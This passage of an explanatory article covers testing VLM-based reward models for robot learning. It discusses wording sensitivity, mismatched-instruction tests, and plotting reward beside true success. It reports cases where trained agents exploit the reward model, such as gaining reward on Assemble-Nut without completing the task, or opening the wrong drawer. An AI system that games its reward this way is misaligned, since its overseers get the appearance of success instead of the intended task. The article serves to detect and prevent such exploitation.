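| "Put the lid on the pot" | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| "Cover the pot with its lid" | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| "The pot should end up closed" | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The middle wording lowers both scores by the same amount. An agent that gets one score at the end of each episode would still learn the same thing, unless the program turns scores into pass or fail at a fixed threshold. The last wording reverses the order and would teach the agent to leave the lid off. So the user should check whether rewording changes the ranking of the recordings, not just how much it changes the scores.

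This test has to use the same recordings for every wording, because robot policies that take instructions are sensitive to wording too. Watts and Cui (2026) found in *Rephrase Before You Act* that one such policy turned on a simulated stove 100% of the time when told to "switch on the stove" and 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". If the robot acted afresh for each wording, the user could not tell whether a change in score came from the scorer or from the robot's behaviour.

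Besides the wording, it is worth varying the order of the evidence and the way the scene is drawn. Neither should affect the verdict, but *GridWM-Judge*, a benchmark of VLM judges in simple grid worlds, reports that verdicts change with both.

### Try instructions that the video does not satisfy

Paraphrasing the instruction should not change a recording's score, and replacing it with an instruction for a different task should lower the score. Lee and colleagues used mismatched instructions to create failure examples for training RoboReward, and the same method makes a good test. A user can take one recording of each of ten different tasks and score every recording against every instruction. Of the 100 scores, only the ten for matching pairs should be high.

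The wrong instructions should be similar to the right one. A low score for "water the plants" on a drawer video is very little evidence that a scorer works, because the mismatch is easy to detect. Easy failures inflated Robometer's overall accuracy for the same reason. "Open the upper drawer" and "close the middle drawer" are much better tests, as are the negated and reordered instructions that Huang and colleagues' models failed to handle.

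Robometer would have failed this test. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, attempts that opened the middle one still scored higher. The model responded to the kind of task but not to which drawer the instruction named. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score for the wrong drawer's instruction from the score for the correct one, but the difference also ranked wrong-drawer attempts above successes.

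### Plot the reward beside real success

Once training starts, the most useful graph shows two curves over time: the reward from the model and the success rate measured without that model. If the reward climbs while success stays flat, the agent is probably exploiting the model.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) reports a case of reward exploitation in Assemble-Nut, a simulated task in which a robot arm has to pick up a nut and fit it over a peg. The reward came from a general-purpose VLM that watched each attempt and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The reward rose during training, which on its own would have looked like progress, but the agent never completed the task in any of five runs. The VLM often reported success too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the nut, and the agent learned to collect that reward.

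The second curve has to come from the simulator's variables or from a person, because another VLM may make the same mistakes. GPT-4o may also make them when it judges finished policies. A person can watch a sample of episodes rather than all of them. If 10% of episodes contain a hack, a random sample of 20 videos will miss it about 12% of the time, and a sample of 30 about 4% of the time. Watching the highest-scoring episodes as well should help, since episodes with an exploit would tend to score high.

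Plotting success alone is not enough, as the drawer task shows. In another of Luo and colleagues' experiments, which began from a different policy, both success and wrong-drawer failures were already rising a quarter of the way through training. The person watching should therefore note what went wrong in each failed episode. Small changes are still hard to catch this way. Wrong-drawer failures in that experiment rose by only 4 points in total, which is too small a change to detect from 30 videos.

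Exploitation can also take the more familiar form, in which the agent's score rises while its success rate falls. In a version of the drawer task where training could only choose which of 24 fixed sequences of random noise to feed the policy, the agent increasingly used the sequences that scored highest. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose by 46 out of 64 episodes while successes fell by 8.

### Tune the instruction on demonstrations

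Sensitivity to wording has a useful side, because some wordings produce a better reward than others. Gumbsch and colleagues' method, Demo2Reward, searches for them before training, using as few as three demonstrations:

1. A person marks the point in each demonstration at which the task is complete.
2. The program cuts each demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and stop at every possible frame. Most of these clips show an unfinished task.
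3. The VLM judges the clips using the current instruction.
4. A second VLM receives a demonstration and examples of the mistakes, and proposes a new instruction.
5. The program keeps the new instruction if it improves the result, and repeats the process 100 times.

The measure of improvement is

(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted)

so avoiding false positives counts for a hundred times as much as recognizing success. On a task where the arm puts a can in its place, the search had this effect:

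| Clips judged successful | Original instruction | Tuned instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 100% | 68.8% |
| Unfinished | 26.1% | 0% |

The measure rises from 0.749 to 1.007. An instruction that made the VLM reject everything would score 1.000, almost as much, but would teach the agent nothing. Gumbsch and colleagues found that a search that reaches such an instruction rarely recovers, so they run ten searches and keep the best result. Missing about a third of the successes is acceptable because false positives slow learning much more than missed successes do.

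The tuned instructions describe what objects look like and list conditions to check, such as whether a mug is fully under the coffee machine. Some are false. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because the gripper makes it look red to the VLM, so correcting the color might make the reward worse.

Agents learned better with the tuned instructions. On four Meta-World tasks, including Assemble-Nut, Demo2Reward outperformed all the other VLM rewards tested, improving success by up to 40%. On pushing a mug, it came close to the true reward. These tasks were hard, and even agents trained on the true reward peaked at only 60% to 80% success. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, the tuned reward did about as well as a hand-made success test. After around 100 episodes, the robot's success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

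The 0% in the table needs some caution because it comes from the same demonstrations the search used. The unfinished clips are all early parts of successful attempts. None shows a dropped can or a robot moving the wrong object, so the search does not select for wording that excludes those failures. Adding a few recordings of plausible mistakes might help. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the instruction could fit the demonstrations too closely and stop working if the camera or lighting changes.

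### Does a generated goal resist exploitation?

The checks so far apply mainly to rewards that score behaviour against text. Sikchi and colleagues argue that VLM rewards "can be hacked", whereas imitating an imagined behaviour, as RLZero does, has a unique solution.

The reasoning is that an agent can maximize a score by spending all its time in the highest-scoring state, while imitating a video requires matching the video's mixture of states. If an imagined video shows the humanoid standing in half its frames and kneeling in the other half, a policy that only kneels has a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69, from the video. The divergence is 0 only if the policy also splits its time equally between standing and kneeling.

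This is true of exact matching, but RLZero takes a shortcut and picks a policy for the reward p_goal / p_data. If the recordings show standing half the time and kneeling 1% of the time, standing earns 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 and kneeling earns 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. The best policy under that reward kneels as much as it can instead of reproducing the mixture. That is harmless here, but if SigLIP had matched one generated frame to the wrong recorded posture, and that posture was rare, the reward could favour the wrong posture for the same reason.

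Other goal-generation systems are easier to exploit. GenRL and TeViR use a neural network to measure similarity to the goal and reward the agent for it, so an agent can exploit the network's errors whether the goal began as a sentence or as a picture. The goal itself may also be wrong, like the frame in GenReward where the gripper had not yet closed around the apple. An agent that matches that frame perfectly has not exploited the reward, but it has not grasped the apple either.

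The main advantage of goal generation is that people can see many of its errors. For each instruction, RLZero produces only 32 imagined frames and 32 recorded ones to check, whereas nobody can check every image that an agent might show to a scorer. Someone still has to check the frames.

A related argument for generative models is that they imitate what is typical. Adjusting an image to maximize a classifier's "cat" score produces a jumble of ears, whiskers and fur, whereas a generative model asked for a cat draws an ordinary one. Similarly, one could train a model on recordings of people doing a task, each with its score, and have it act as people do when they score well. People seldom knock over vases while cleaning, so the agent would seldom do so.

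This kind of agent, trained on recordings of people, can't do much better than the best of them. To improve further, it has to learn from its own attempts, and then any hack it finds enters the training data with a high score. The agent might adopt the hack gradually. If the program stores 10,000 attempts and aims for the top 5%, the hack is one example among 500, and people may have time to notice it. But a network can sometimes generalize from a single striking example, so people can't count on a slow change. The agent is also least reliable in situations the recordings don't cover.

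The drawer experiments show another weakness in the argument. The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts, so this behaviour was typical, and it scored well. An agent that imitated its own high-scoring attempts would therefore have copied it. In goal generation, only the goal is typical. The system still searches for any behaviour that reaches that goal, and a picture of a clean room does not show how the room was cleaned.

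### What the instruction leaves out

An agent can also satisfy a perfectly accurate scorer and still disappoint the user, because the instruction left something out. Rocamonde and colleagues judged their humanoid by criteria that a person would take for granted but that were missing from their short prompts. For hands on hips, the hands could not be on the chest. For crossed arms, it was not enough for the hands to touch. For the lotus position, the knees had to face outwards and the feet inwards. Writing such a list before training takes little effort and helps show what the instruction is missing. The list then serves as the guide for labelling images and videos.

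A picture answers some of these questions but raises others. An image of a kneeling humanoid shows how many knees should be on the floor. It also shows one particular arm position, which the user may not care about, and the agent may give up a steadier kneel to copy it. A sentence or picture describing the finished task usually doesn't specify what the agent should leave unchanged.

The instruction "Open the middle drawer", for example, doesn't specify that the upper drawer should stay put. Luo and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the middle drawer opened, whatever happened to the upper one. After training with Robometer, the share of attempts that pulled the upper drawer further open rose by 16 percentage points. Wrong-drawer failures rose by only about 11 points, so some of the new successes also moved the upper drawer. Their re-rendered reward neither credits nor penalizes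 moving the upper drawer, so a user who wants it left alone would have to add a penalty.

Rocamonde and colleagues expect better VLMs to misinterpret fewer sentences, but a better model cannot supply a preference that the user never expressed. They think the risk grows as tasks become harder to describe in one prompt, and suggest that a VLM could ask the user questions before training. They also say that "it will be crucial to use independent monitoring" to ensure that agents trained on automated feedback behave as intended. For the kneeling humanoid, a person with the power to stop the training could regularly check a sample of episodes against the written criteria.
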